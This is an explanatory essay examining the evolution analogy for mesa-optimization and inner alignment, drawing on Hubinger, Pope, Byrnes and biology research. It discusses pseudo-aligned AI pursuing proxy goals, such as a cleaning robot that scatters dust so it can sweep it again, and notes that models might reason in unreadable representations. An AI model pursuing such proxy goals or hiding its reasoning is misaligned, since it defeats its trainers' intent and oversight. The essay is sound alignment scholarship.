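People who accept fitness as the objective still disagree about what fitness measures. In some versions of the evolution example, genes have the goal of making as many copies of a particular molecule as possible. If selection literally favored this, organisms should fill their cells with spare genomes, since DNA takes few resources to make. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei, along with the DNA inside. Critics conclude that selection spreads heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them.

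This is a slight overstatement. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves from place to place within a genome and can spread without benefiting the organism. And natural selection cannot spread a trait that offspring do not inherit, however useful it is. Grafen's model avoids the problem by counting only the gene copies in successful gametes, the eggs and sperm that contribute to offspring, which excludes both spare copies in the liver and traits that no gamete passes on.

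The way we state evolution's objective affects how far human goals seem to be from it. Many people want descendants who take after them, but hardly anyone wants more copies of a molecule. "Risks from Learned Optimization" states the objective in terms of how common one's alleles are in the population, which makes the gap look wider.

### What each use of the example needs

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution mainly to show that a base optimizer can produce an optimizer with a different objective. The example works if variants differ, the more successful ones become more common, and one of the results is a creature with goals of its own. The objective does not have to be written down anywhere. The cycles do not undermine the example either. Byrnes points out that the human drives people usually mention, such as love and friendship, were stable in early human evolution.

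A claim that someone does poorly by evolution's standard needs a measure of success, but that measure need not be permanent. Inclusive fitness can be used to compare individuals in the same population at the same time, but not to assess a whole species. Some people argue that humans are well aligned with evolution because there are billions of them, and others cite falling birth rates as evidence of misalignment. A population's growth or decline is a poor test of either claim, because the hawk-dove population lost half its mean payoff while selection worked normally and every animal made its best response.

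The paper's two-level formula is stricter, because it requires the base optimizer to choose the parameters that score highest on a single function. No color stays best among the lizards, and in the sickle-cell case the best combination of genes cannot spread to the whole population. The formula therefore fits a training run with a fixed loss function better than evolution.

Sotala distinguishes two lessons that people draw from evolution about AI. The weaker one is that a goal can persist after circumstances change, even if it no longer has the effects that selection once favored. Selection by results is enough to support this lesson, and Sotala accepts it. The stronger one is that a system will end up pursuing something almost unrecognizable even if its programmers train it on one objective throughout. Evolution supports this lesson only if it resembles long training on a single unchanging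 criterion, and Sotala disputes that it does. Programmers can reward a network for labeling pictures correctly throughout its training, whereas evolution favored many different traits at different times.

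## Whether humans are mesa-optimizers, and what produced their goals

The evolution example depends on humans searching through options according to an objective of their own. Daniel Filan questioned Hubinger about this in their 2021 interview on AXRP, because people spend so much of the day on autopilot. They jump at a loud noise, keep an appointment because it is in the calendar, and work out how to get some food when they are hungry. They do these things without searching every possible sequence of actions for the one that would make them richest or do the most good. Filan asked whether such a person is a mesa-optimizer and, if so, what the mesa-objective is.

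Hubinger replied that running a massive search before moving each muscle would take far too much computation, but that people can still be searching without doing this. He suggested modeling a person as a collection of heuristics that the person occasionally revises by careful planning. He said the brain clearly plans at least some of the time, but did not claim to know which algorithm it runs.

On this account, Filan's cases differ in how they involve search. Jumping at a noise is an inborn reflex that involves no search by the person. Keeping an appointment takes no search on the day, but the person probably weighed some alternatives when making it, and the calendar entry stores the result. Cooking involves a small search through what is in the fridge and what the person could make from it. Filan noticed that someone who picks a strategy at the start of the year is therefore still a mesa-optimizer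 while carrying it out.

Filan asked whether a person who decides to play Go and then starts planning moves is a mesa-mesa-optimizer, since one search has led to another. Hubinger thought not, because the person probably uses the same mental machinery to plan moves as to decide whether to play. On this view there is one optimizer, which optimizes for different things at different times. A further level would require the brain to search through possible ways of optimizing and select one.

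Of the four examples, Go is the best evidence that people search. A player imagines a move and the reply, then drops the move if the position looks bad. The criterion, winning, is also explicit, but it lasts only as long as the game, whereas Hubinger and colleagues write of "the objective function stored in the human brain" as if there were one. If winning at Go serves some more lasting objective, the example depends on that objective, and nobody can say what it is. Hubinger acknowledged this difficulty, remarking that people have been trying more or less forever to say what human values are. He still held that humans have goals in a mechanistic sense, because they compare strategies and choose those with the properties they are looking for.

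A skeptic might answer that people only look as if they have goals. Hubinger said something similar about OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The programs behaved as though they were trying to win, but he guessed that they were a collection of heuristics with little search and no coherent internal objective, and that gradient descent had kept the heuristics that won games. Much of human behavior may have a similar explanation, though it is hard to see how it would cover someone working out an unfamiliar position in a board game.

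Asking people what they want does not settle the matter either. Filan described a badly written maze program in which the variable "my_utility" is the length of the path and the function "my_maximizer" actually minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it seeks long ones. Hubinger said its mesa-objective is the negative of the labeled utility, since that is what the search selects for. People's reports of their own values may also be unreliable labels. A man who sincerely says he wants to be rich but turns down every job that would take up his evenings is choosing by some other criterion.

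The case that humans use search is therefore much stronger than the case that they store a single objective. Hubinger called humans mesa-optimizers "of a form" and described them as a "relatively non-central" example.

### Learning within a lifetime

People acquire most of their specific goals, such as winning at Go, by learning. Natural selection acts on genomes, which specify the brain's structure, its learning rules and the circuits that produce reward. The brain's structure, rules and circuits then interact with decades of experience to produce an adult. So the base optimizer of a human mind could be either evolution, which the 2019 paper names, or learning within a lifetime.

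Byrnes directs this objection at the 2019 paper by name in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Programmers write the code for a learning algorithm, the algorithm trains an agent, and the agent plays. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained agent. Evolution matches none of the three, because the programmers do its job when they write the code.

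Byrnes's conclusion is mainly a forecast that people will design the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves, rather than leave an automated search to discover it, as evolution discovered the brain's. Automated search suits programs that need little computing power to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms suit it less because they rest on a few simple principles and take enormous computing power to run. Byrnes expected very difficult inner alignment problems with either approach.

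Neuroscience offers some support for treating lifetime learning as an optimizer with its own objective. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns patterns in the world, and a steering subsystem, which sends it the signals it learns from. The steering subsystem also handles reflexes that an animal needs from birth, so Filan's example of jumping at a noise would belong there, and his example of playing Go would belong to the learning subsystem. The signals are analogous to the reward functions that train AI systems, though more diverse and specific to each species. In this respect lifetime learning fits the paper's definition of an optimizer better than evolution does, because a brain produces reward signals, while nothing in nature computes an organism's fitness as selection proceeds.

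### Pope's version of the objection

In 2023 Filan introduced Quintin Pope on AXRP as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an approach to alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) argues that evolution optimized the human learning process and reward circuitry rather than optimizing human values directly. He concludes that once someone knows a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, knowing what evolution selected for doesn't help predict what that person will value.

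Pope concludes that anyone who wants to know how an AI's values will relate to its training should look at how people's values relate to their rewards. Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, and learning adjusts the brain in the same way, while evolution affects thoughts only through a genome, which has far fewer adjustable parts than either. There is also more evidence about human learning, because billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains in different places, and researchers can observe their learning and even experiment on it. The human species evolved only once, under pressures nobody can now measure precisely.

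Pope at first gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training, evolution about 4%, and everything else, including current machine learning, the other 36%. These were rough personal estimates, and according to a later note, they had shifted a good deal toward machine learning results. Readers of the essay gave reasons to put more weight on evolution. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that evolution also produced the values of other animals, which adds many cases, though perhaps none that can reflect on its goals as humans do. Another commenter noted that people differ little from one another in ability, so human learning provides little evidence about minds at very different levels, while evolution produced everything from ants to humans.

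One commenter thought 4% absurd on other grounds, arguing that if learning accounts for nearly everything, a snake with human intelligence that went to school with human children should end up with nearly human values. Pope replied that the percentages measured evidence about AI, not the share of human values that comes from the genes. The snake would lack human reward circuitry, so the same lessons would probably leave it with very different values. Pope's objection is therefore compatible with the genome having a large influence on what people want. Pope denies only that evolution selected those wants in the way that gradient descent selects a network's weights.

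### Evolution as a meta-optimizer

The two-level formula in the 2019 paper goes straight from the parameters θ to a mesa-objective. With learning in between, it needs a middle line:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[fitness(π)]

where φ = the result of a lifetime's learning from the reward R_θ

and π = argmax over π of E[V_φ(π)]

The genome θ builds a brain with a reward system, R_θ. Experience and reward shape the brain's connections, φ, which contain the adult's values, V_φ. The adult then does what best serves those values, and natural selection acts on the behavior. The grid-world simulations by Singh and colleagues included the first two steps, since the researchers searched over reward functions and let each agent learn under one.

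Evolution here shapes a learning process, which is the role of a meta-optimizer in the paper. The match is only partial, because a meta-optimizer's task is to produce a good optimizer, and natural selection does not favor good learning for its own sake. A gene that makes an animal learn faster will disappear if the extra brain tissue reduces the animal's number of offspring by more than faster learning increases it. Learning spread because it helped animals survive and breed, which is closer to mesa-optimization.

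The definitions therefore allow another reading, in which the brain's learning process is evolution's mesa-optimizer. The paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers, and this one optimizes for reward. If a child's brain also learns how to plan, the planner is a mesa-optimizer one level further down. It would meet the condition Hubinger set when discussing Go, because the brain would have searched through ways of thinking and kept one that optimizes. If people instead inherit their planning machinery and learn only what to use it for, there is no extra level. Neither the paper nor the interview settles which is the case.

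Machine learning also has borderline cases, such as OpenAI's RL². The system trained in many different environments and had to figure out each one as it went along, so it learned to do reinforcement learning. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that this seemed the closest existing research to what the paper describes, although nobody knew whether the system was searching internally. One could equally call its training meta-optimization, since the researchers deliberately produced a system that learns.

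The extended formula also oversimplifies people by having them finish learning before they act. Byrnes points out that a person who works on a hard question for ten minutes uses in the last five what they learned in the first five. Without constant learning, the person would be like an amnesiac and could barely hold a conversation. If lifetime learning is the base optimizer, it never stops changing the mesa-optimizer. Byrnes concedes that the division into an outer and an inner algorithm is "kinda unhelpful" here.

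### What each choice implies about reward and values

| | Evolution as base optimizer | Lifetime learning as base optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genomes, over generations | Connections in one brain |
| Base objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward, along with accurate prediction of what the senses will report |
| Learned algorithm | The brain, including its ways of learning | What one person has learned |
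| Mesa-objective | What people want | What that person wants |
| Place of reward | Inside the mesa-optimizer | The base objective |
| Counterpart of the programmers | None | Evolution, which intends nothing |
| Example of a gap | A decision not to have children | Turning down an available pleasure |

If evolution is the base optimizer, the theory predicts a gap between fitness and what people want, but it makes no definite prediction about reward. Reward is then a part of the human mind like any other. Someone might guess that reward is the mesa-objective, in which case we would expect people to seek as much of it as they can get.

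If lifetime learning is the base optimizer, reward has the same role as the score used to train a network, and adults may value things other than reward. Pope thinks they do. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits to the maximum but also killed a member of their family. Past rewards helped form their love of their family, and because of that love they would now turn down a much larger reward. By this standard humans are misaligned too, and Pope does not claim that inner alignment is easy. The button is only a thought experiment, and some people do care mainly about pleasure, but the guess about most people seems safe.

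Pope disputes how strange the resulting values are. People's values usually have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving this person great power would change that. Human wants look much less bizarre when seen as products of childhood than when judged as a way of maximizing fitness.

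Some values fit this picture badly. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care about the vast number of future lives that humanity could fail to bring about, though nobody gets frequent rewards for protecting them. Nora Belrose, who had suggested that human values come from dense, repeated feedback on things like food, sex and love, replied that people acquire such distant goals through culture, which took thousands of years even to develop the idea of a long future. Sourbut raised a similar question about the wish for descendants and a legacy. Social approval might reward that wish within a lifetime, but social norms also spread by a kind of selection, so part of the explanation would again be evolutionary.

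The choice of base optimizer also determines which kind of failure the 2019 example illustrates. If evolution plays the programmers' role, the outer alignment problem roughly corresponds to the gap between fitness and reward, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between reward and values. When a couple use contraception and enjoy sex as much as they would without it, their reward circuits work as they always have, but the link between those rewards and offspring has failed. This is more like training a network on a badly chosen objective than like a network learning the wrong goal from a good one. A monk who gives up sex for a religious ideal better illustrates values that diverge from reward. The paper's example, a decision not to have children, could be either kind of failure, depending on the reasons for it.

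The base objective of lifetime learning is also not obvious. When a reader of Pope's essay asked what it was, Belrose called it somewhat indeterminate, but suggested that it is to learn things that promoted genetic fitness in the ancestral environment, such as cooperation, a fear of death and a taste for sugar. By that description, people are aligned quite well. Dai replied that one can always achieve alignment by making the target easy enough to hit. Belrose's description does fit people largely because it was written with human desires already in view. Reward is the safer choice of base objective, because researchers can in principle measure it independently of what people come to value.

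### Separate training runs

Writers who use the evolution example often treat the ancestral environment as training and modern life as deployment. Pope (2023) rejects this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that people learn throughout their lives, so a person born today was not trained in the ancestral environment. Pope instead treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of roughly the same system on different data. On this view, the difference in what they want does not show that a trained system will misbehave when its circumstances change.

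A child who loves ice cream, for example, ate it, got a reward and wanted more, rather than learning to seek fruit and then wrongly applying that lesson to dessert. A real case of training followed by deployment would require changing the surroundings of a person whose values have already formed, as the button does.

This correction is right about values, but it does not apply to the reward circuits. Selection shaped the taste for sugar in environments where sweet food was scarce, and people have nearly the same taste now that sweet food is plentiful in supermarkets. The comparison with training and deployment therefore still holds for the reward circuits.

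Pope lists three things an AI developer would have to do to repeat evolution's situation: build an inner optimizer whose training objective doesn't refer to human goals, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. In humans, the inner optimizer is the brain, and its objective is a mixture of reward and prediction that doesn't refer to inclusive fitness. Even at only two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, for each step evolution takes. Evolution also never intervenes when someone starts learning the wrong things. Pope isn't surprised that this arrangement produced creatures indifferent to fitness, and thinks no sane developer would copy it.

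One reply compares evolution to the whole AI industry instead of a single developer, and a lifetime to each training run. Many companies start training runs, some with objectives that mention no human values, and some check the result properly only at the end. Methods that do well on benchmarks attract funding and imitators, and so spread. This comes closer to meeting Pope's conditions than one might expect, although companies, unlike natural selection, can foresee a problem and stop.

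### "Hyperparameters for minds"

A shorter form of the objection circulates on alignment forums, where people say that evolution grows hyperparameters for minds rather than minds themselves. Hyperparameters are settings that programmers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of each adjustment to its weights. Matt He, commenting on Pope's essay, drew the same comparison but called it imperfect, because genes influence a person's learning much less directly, through factors such as brain design and neurotransmitters.

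Comparing evolution to a hyperparameter search also understates evolution's part. Such a search adjusts a few numbers in an algorithm that people have already written, whereas evolution designed the brain's algorithm "100% from scratch", in Byrnes's words. The genome is more like the whole program, including the reward function, than a list of settings. But the objection does not depend on this distinction, because in either case something other than evolution did the learning.

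Defenders of the example have called this a nitpick. They argue that the example only has to show that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X, and that humans show this even with a learning process between evolution and their goals. Defenders also distinguish two ways of using the example. One is to infer directly that AIs will be misaligned with their training because humans are misaligned with evolution, which even some defenders think is a poor argument by itself. The other is to draw attention to features of AI training that might produce unwanted goals, which people can then study without referring to evolution.

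Critics respond that lessons carry over only between processes that work in similar ways. If evolution and gradient descent share nothing relevant beyond the name "optimization", one can pick a different comparison and get a different answer. This is a fair objection to using evolution to estimate how likely or how severe misalignment will be. It does not refute the narrower claim that optimization can produce agents whose goals differ from what was optimized for. That claim needs only one true case, and lifetime learning provides a second, since reward shapes people and most of them want other things besides reward.

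Someone who distrusts the evolution analogy can still reach a similar worry from human learning. One forum thought experiment replaces natural selection with a designer who, 100,000 years ago, gave humans a powerful learning algorithm and a sensible set of drives, including pain at injury and pleasure in sugar. The designer tested them on the savanna and left. Their descendants now avoid walking under ladders, explore video games without leaving the house, and take drugs to suppress the hunger the designer gave them. The designer represents AI programmers, and a human lifetime represents the training of an AI. Even a designer who worked carefully on the drives would not have known what people would come to care about, especially once they could invent new things to want.

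### Models that reason before they answer

Some forum writers have extended the two-level picture to language models that reason at length before answering. Training adjusts such a model's weights. When the model is given a problem, it works in writing, often trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. What it has written affects what it does next, although its weights stay the same. These writers suggest that the weights correspond to a genome and the reasoning to a lifetime of learning. One asked whether very long reasoning on hard problems more or less meets Pope's three conditions.

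Training that rewards only correct answers partly resembles evolution, because the objective doesn't include human values and the model may be free to choose its own methods. But the disparity between the two levels of optimization is much smaller than in evolution. A model that writes 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on one problem takes 30,000 steps of reasoning, while Pope estimates that the brain makes 40,000 times as many updates in a human generation.

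Training and evolution also differ in kind in two ways. Trainers can reward or penalize the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer, whereas natural selection cannot act on what an animal saw or thought by encoding it in its offspring's genes. And a newborn starts without its parents' learned knowledge, but a model begins each problem with everything already in its weights, including a great deal about human values from its training text. A model can know about those values without sharing them, but that knowledge gives training something to build on. The first difference is less likely to last, because developers may find that models solve problems better when they reason in internal representations that nobody can read.

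## Why natural selection would produce brains that plan

Hubinger and colleagues return to evolution in section 2.1, where they ask which tasks favor mesa-optimizers. Tic-tac-toe doesn't, because a network can play it perfectly by following a few simple rules instead of searching. But they say that human survival on the savanna did seem to benefit from search.

The main explanation in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is that varied environments favor mesa-optimizers. A rule fixed in advance has to work in whatever situation comes up, whereas a system that searches for actions needs to find a good one only for its current situation, and it can do so even if that situation is new. The base optimizer can respond to a new situation only afterwards, by changing the system.

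In the paper's illustration, natural selection optimizes across a very wide range of situations, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, have to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in more complex ways because they do some of the optimizing themselves, in the situation they face. The paper gives the same explanation for why humans do so much better than other species, especially in unfamiliar environments.

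### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument into a small model. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* explains how to calculate the number of bits from the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the process has applied 10 bits.

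The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the learned algorithm applies by itself in each situation.
- f(x) is the power that the base optimizer must spend to produce an algorithm capable of x.

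The base optimizer spends the remainder, P − f(x), on tuning fixed responses, and has to divide it among the N situations. The learned algorithm can apply all of x to whichever situation it faces. The total for each situation is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the x that makes this as large as possible, without letting f(x) exceed P.

The paper gives no numbers, but suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². Raising x by one bit then uses about 2x bits of P, which would otherwise give each situation 2x/N bits of tuning. More search helps until x reaches N/2 or P is used up at x = 100, whichever comes first.

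| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation at the best x | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With two situations, search makes almost no difference. With 100, the base optimizer does best by using a quarter of its available bits to produce search, which leaves 75 bits of tuning for each situation. With 1,000, the ideal amount of search would be 500 bits, but producing that would take 250,000 bits, more than the base optimizer has, so it uses all its bits to produce 100 bits of search. Beyond 200 situations, adding more no longer hurts a system that searches, while one that relies on tuned responses keeps getting worse.

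The result depends heavily on f. Suppose a planner needs 9,000 bits of machinery before it does anything useful, so that f(x) is 9,000 + x². The budget then allows at most about 32 bits of search. That is much worse than the 100 bits available without search when N is 100, but better than the 10 bits available when N is 1,000.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a related obstacle they call reachability. Local search methods, including natural selection, improve a system in small steps, each of which has to help or at least do little harm. A large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. Natural selection might therefore never reach a planner, even one that would have been very useful.

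### Where biology departs from the model

Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", including that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. They also admit that N is somewhat vague, because an environment can be constant in its broad features and random in its details.

Arabidopsis, a small weed that biologists often study, stores starch by day and lives on it at night. Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, found that it uses the starch at a nearly constant rate, so that the supply lasts almost exactly until dawn. If darkness comes early or the leaves hold less starch, the plant uses it more slowly. In effect, the plant divides its starch by the hours left until dawn, so 60 units and 12 hours would give 5 units an hour. The researchers propose chemical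 reactions that could do this without comparing any alternatives.

So a single fixed rule can use immediate information to handle countless different nights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" mentions the use of such information as something animals gain by optimizing for themselves, but using it does not require search.

A complex policy doesn't require planning either. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the genome encodes most animal behavior. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species digs like its biological parents. Natural selection seems to have tuned these complex policies fairly directly. "Risks from Learned Optimization" contrasts simple plants with animals that optimize, which leaves out a great deal of animal life.

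Zador agrees that changing environments limit inborn behavior, but draws a different conclusion, that they favor learning. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. It can learn a route to a grove without ever comparing possible routes. By the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization", such an animal might qualify as a mesa-optimizer without planning anything.

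The model also assumes that the cost of building a searcher does not depend on N, on the grounds that optimization looks much the same in every environment. When the series appeared online, a reader objected that useful optimizers have a lot of knowledge about their problems built in. The authors then softened a footnote, which now describes the cost as only "relatively independent" of the environment. Evidence from animals seems to support the reader's objection. Rat pups begin to form a mental map the first time they explore open ground outside the nest, which suggests that they inherit machinery specifically for dealing with space. A species that faced other kinds of problems might have to evolve different machinery.

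The budget P works differently in biology too. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit on how many bits selection can add in a generation. The limit is proportional to population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. A large population can therefore have a bigger budget than a small one over the same number of generations. Mutation also keeps eroding the information selection has added, so some selection is needed to maintain it. The toy model leaves out this maintenance. Including it might strengthen the case for search, if one planner takes less selection to maintain than the many separate rules it replaces.

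The resources needed to run a planning brain are a reason for selection not to produce one. The model counts what it takes to build a searcher but not what it takes to use one, although a footnote adds that limited computing power limits x. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* notes that the calories a larger brain needs may prevent planning from evolving, and that inborn rules or simple associations often work nearly as well. It expects planning in only a subset of animals. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that penalizing a machine's running time should favor ready-made heuristics.

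These departures change the point at which search becomes advantageous, and in some lineages it may never be. They do not undermine the basic reasoning that an ability used in every situation can be more useful than many responses that each work in only one.

### Planning and habit in simulated prey

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) comes close to testing the argument. In its simulations, prey crosses a grid to reach safety while a predator hunts it. Prey that acts from habit picks a route that has worked before and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. Prey that plans imagines its own moves and the predator's replies, covering up to 5,000 states, then takes one step and plans again. This lets it look about six moves ahead on a grid where the shortest route to safety takes 14.

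In open grids, which represented water, habit did as well as planning at every visual range. The two also did equally well on land that was nearly empty or very cluttered. Planning had a clear advantage only in moderate clutter, where patches of open ground alternated with cover, as on a savanna. Prey that planned there used the obstacles in ways that resembled hiding and diversion.

Planning was worthwhile where the best move depended on what the predator did next. Variety alone was not enough, since the predator's starting point varied in all of these environments. This fits the paper's remark that search does well in environments that are "diverse" and "branching", but it suggests that branching matters more.

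The comparison favored planning in some ways. The habit-driven prey could not react to the predator at all, whereas a real animal can react by reflex. The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A reader of the 2019 series had already objected that search generalizes well only when a system can judge its options and their consequences accurately. But Mugan and MacIver also helped the habit-driven prey by giving it successful routes that the planner had found.

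They connect their results to vertebrates' move onto land, which began around 380 million years ago. As *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes it, most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so fish depend on extremely quick escape responses. On land an animal can see at least a hundred times farther, which gives it time to consider what to do. This may help explain why many land animals plan, but not why humans plan so much more than the rest.

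### Compression and the information funnel

The paper gives another argument for search, which doesn't require a varied environment. Base optimizers generally select simpler algorithms, and a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a complicated policy. Suppose the training data contain a single, very long maze. A network could store every turn, but a route with 10,000 left-or-right choices could take 10,000 bits to write down, while a general method for finding paths stays the same size however long the maze is. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, the base optimizer may find the general method, which would also solve other mazes. Chess and Go are similar, because one strategy works across a vast number of positions. Compression would not help a network that had to memorize random noise, because noise has no structure.

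Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution is under extra pressure to compress because of what they call an information funnel. Gradient descent sets each weight of a network directly, but natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies the brain's detailed structure only indirectly, so everything the brain inherits has to be encoded in the genome. This pressure might favor mesa-optimizers, and it might also affect which goals they have if a goal of fitness takes a long description.

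The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador puts the genome at about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and can carry at most 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, and specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a much more conservative one bit per connection, or 10¹⁴ bits in total, which is still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

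The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of all possible connections among the worm's 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million.

Genome length is not a fixed limit, however. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Hledík and colleagues add that much of the human sequence is to some degree random, so it probably contains far less information than a sequence of its length could hold. The amount of information that selection can build up and maintain may be a tighter constraint than the amount of DNA.

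The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for wiring them, but it doesn't follow that those rules must produce a planner. For example, the short rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size, and such a grid is unlikely to plan anything.

Recent experiments with artificial networks support this caution. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one that reads handwritten digits. The small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection. It had 322 times fewer parameters than the larger network, which reached 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. Accuracy was still 79% at 1,038-fold compression. The compressed digit-reader did not learn to recognize clothing any faster, but some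 of what a similar method extracted from color photographs carried over to pictures of house numbers.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to networks that have to remember sequences of ones and zeros. The number of trained parameters rose in proportion to the task's difficulty when they trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed nearly constant when a small network generated those connections. The generated connections were also much more regular, and in networks with smaller modules they were less affected by random disturbance.

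In these experiments, compression produced inborn ability and orderly wiring, but neither team reports that a network learned to search. Search is of little use in recognizing a digit. Compression favors compact solutions of any kind, and whether the most compact one is a planner depends on the task.

Hubinger and colleagues present the funnel as a difference between evolution and deep learning. If it helped to produce brains that plan, the human case is weaker evidence about networks trained by gradient descent, which lack it. They list other pressures toward simplicity in machine learning, including penalties on complex settings of the weights, limits on a network's size, and a tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty. They also expect that a funnel might appear if an automated process had to learn one way of designing networks for many different problems.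 The experiments on genomic bottlenecks show that engineers can build a funnel into deep learning, since both teams trained their small networks by gradient descent.

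## Pseudo-alignment and proxy alignment, tested on human desires

Explaining why evolution favored search does not explain what people search for, because a brain that plans could be planning for anything. For machines, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers, such as the maze network that seeks the green arrow, from *robustly aligned* ones, whose mesa-objective agrees with the base objective even in situations not covered in training.

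In the paper's maze example, all the doors happen to be red during training, so a system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score the same. If the programmers then make the doors blue and add some red objects, a robustly aligned system goes to the doors, while a pseudo-aligned one navigates just as skillfully to the red objects.

Neither these definitions nor the finer ones that follow mention evolution. Section 3 of the paper introduces biology only after the definitions are complete, as a case that "may illustrate" an argument about proxies. Programmers can still use the categories for machines even if human desires fit them badly.

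### Cleaning robots and causal graphs

The paper outlines three kinds of pseudo-alignment (proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment) and states that nobody has a complete theory of what produces them. In *proxy alignment*, the mesa-optimizer pursues something causally linked to the base objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with robots trained to clean floors.

One robot's objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will. The paper calls this kind of alignment *side-effect alignment*, because the clean floor was a side effect of the sweeping.

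Another robot's objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans floors as a means of collecting dust, which is called *instrumental alignment*. In a home with potted plants, it may vacuum up the soil instead if that works better.

The two cases differ in the direction of causation, which the paper draws as a graph. An arrow means that more of one thing brings about more of the other:

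- Side-effect alignment: O_mesa → O_base
- Instrumental alignment: O_base → O_mesa
- The general case: O_mesa ← X → O_base

In the general case, some third thing, X, raises both objectives. The paper doesn't give a robot example of this, but one could imagine a robot whose objective is to hear its own motor hum. It runs the motor to produce the hum, and running it also cleans the floor as long as the robot is moving across it. Once the robot can run the motor while parked in a corner, the programmers no longer get a clean floor.

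### Sex, children and status

Hubinger and colleagues do not place any human desire on the graph. The placements below are based on their definitions, and some are debatable.

The desire for sex fits side-effect alignment because sex produced children whether or not the couple had children in mind. Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) calls sex a reliable proxy for reproduction in an environment without contraceptives. The proxy was imperfect even then, since sex during pregnancy produces no additional child, but an arrow in the graph requires only that more sex generally lead to more children, and contraception removes that link.

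Understanding this history does not make people's desires aim at reproduction. Alexander knows why he has a sex drive, but that knowledge has not turned it into a wish to reproduce.

Contraception also makes the desire for children more important. When couples can have sex without conceiving, the number of children they have depends much more on how many they want.

The desire for the company of one's own children fits instrumental alignment, because people who want a child to raise usually get one by reproducing. Adoption lets people satisfy this desire without reproducing, as contraception does for the desire for sex, but this happens less often because adopting is seldom easier than giving birth. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight notes in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that some people adopt at great cost, and that others freeze their eggs or go through difficult fertility treatment.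 If adopting became much easier than giving birth, people would more often satisfy the desire without increasing their fitness.

Status may be an example of the general case. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich distinguish dominance, which rests on aggression and threats, from prestige, which people gain through competence or the ability to benefit others. In a small band, skill at hunting brings in meat, which helps the hunter's children survive, and also earns respect. Someone who cared only about respect would practice hunting and raise more surviving children as a result. Today, a person can earn respect through skill at chess without helping their children survive.

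Status does not fit neatly into one category, since one desire can occupy more than one place in the graph. If respected people also attract more partners, there is an arrow from status to reproduction, and status is partly a case of side-effect alignment. Dominance also complicates the fit, because it does not depend on a useful skill in the same way.

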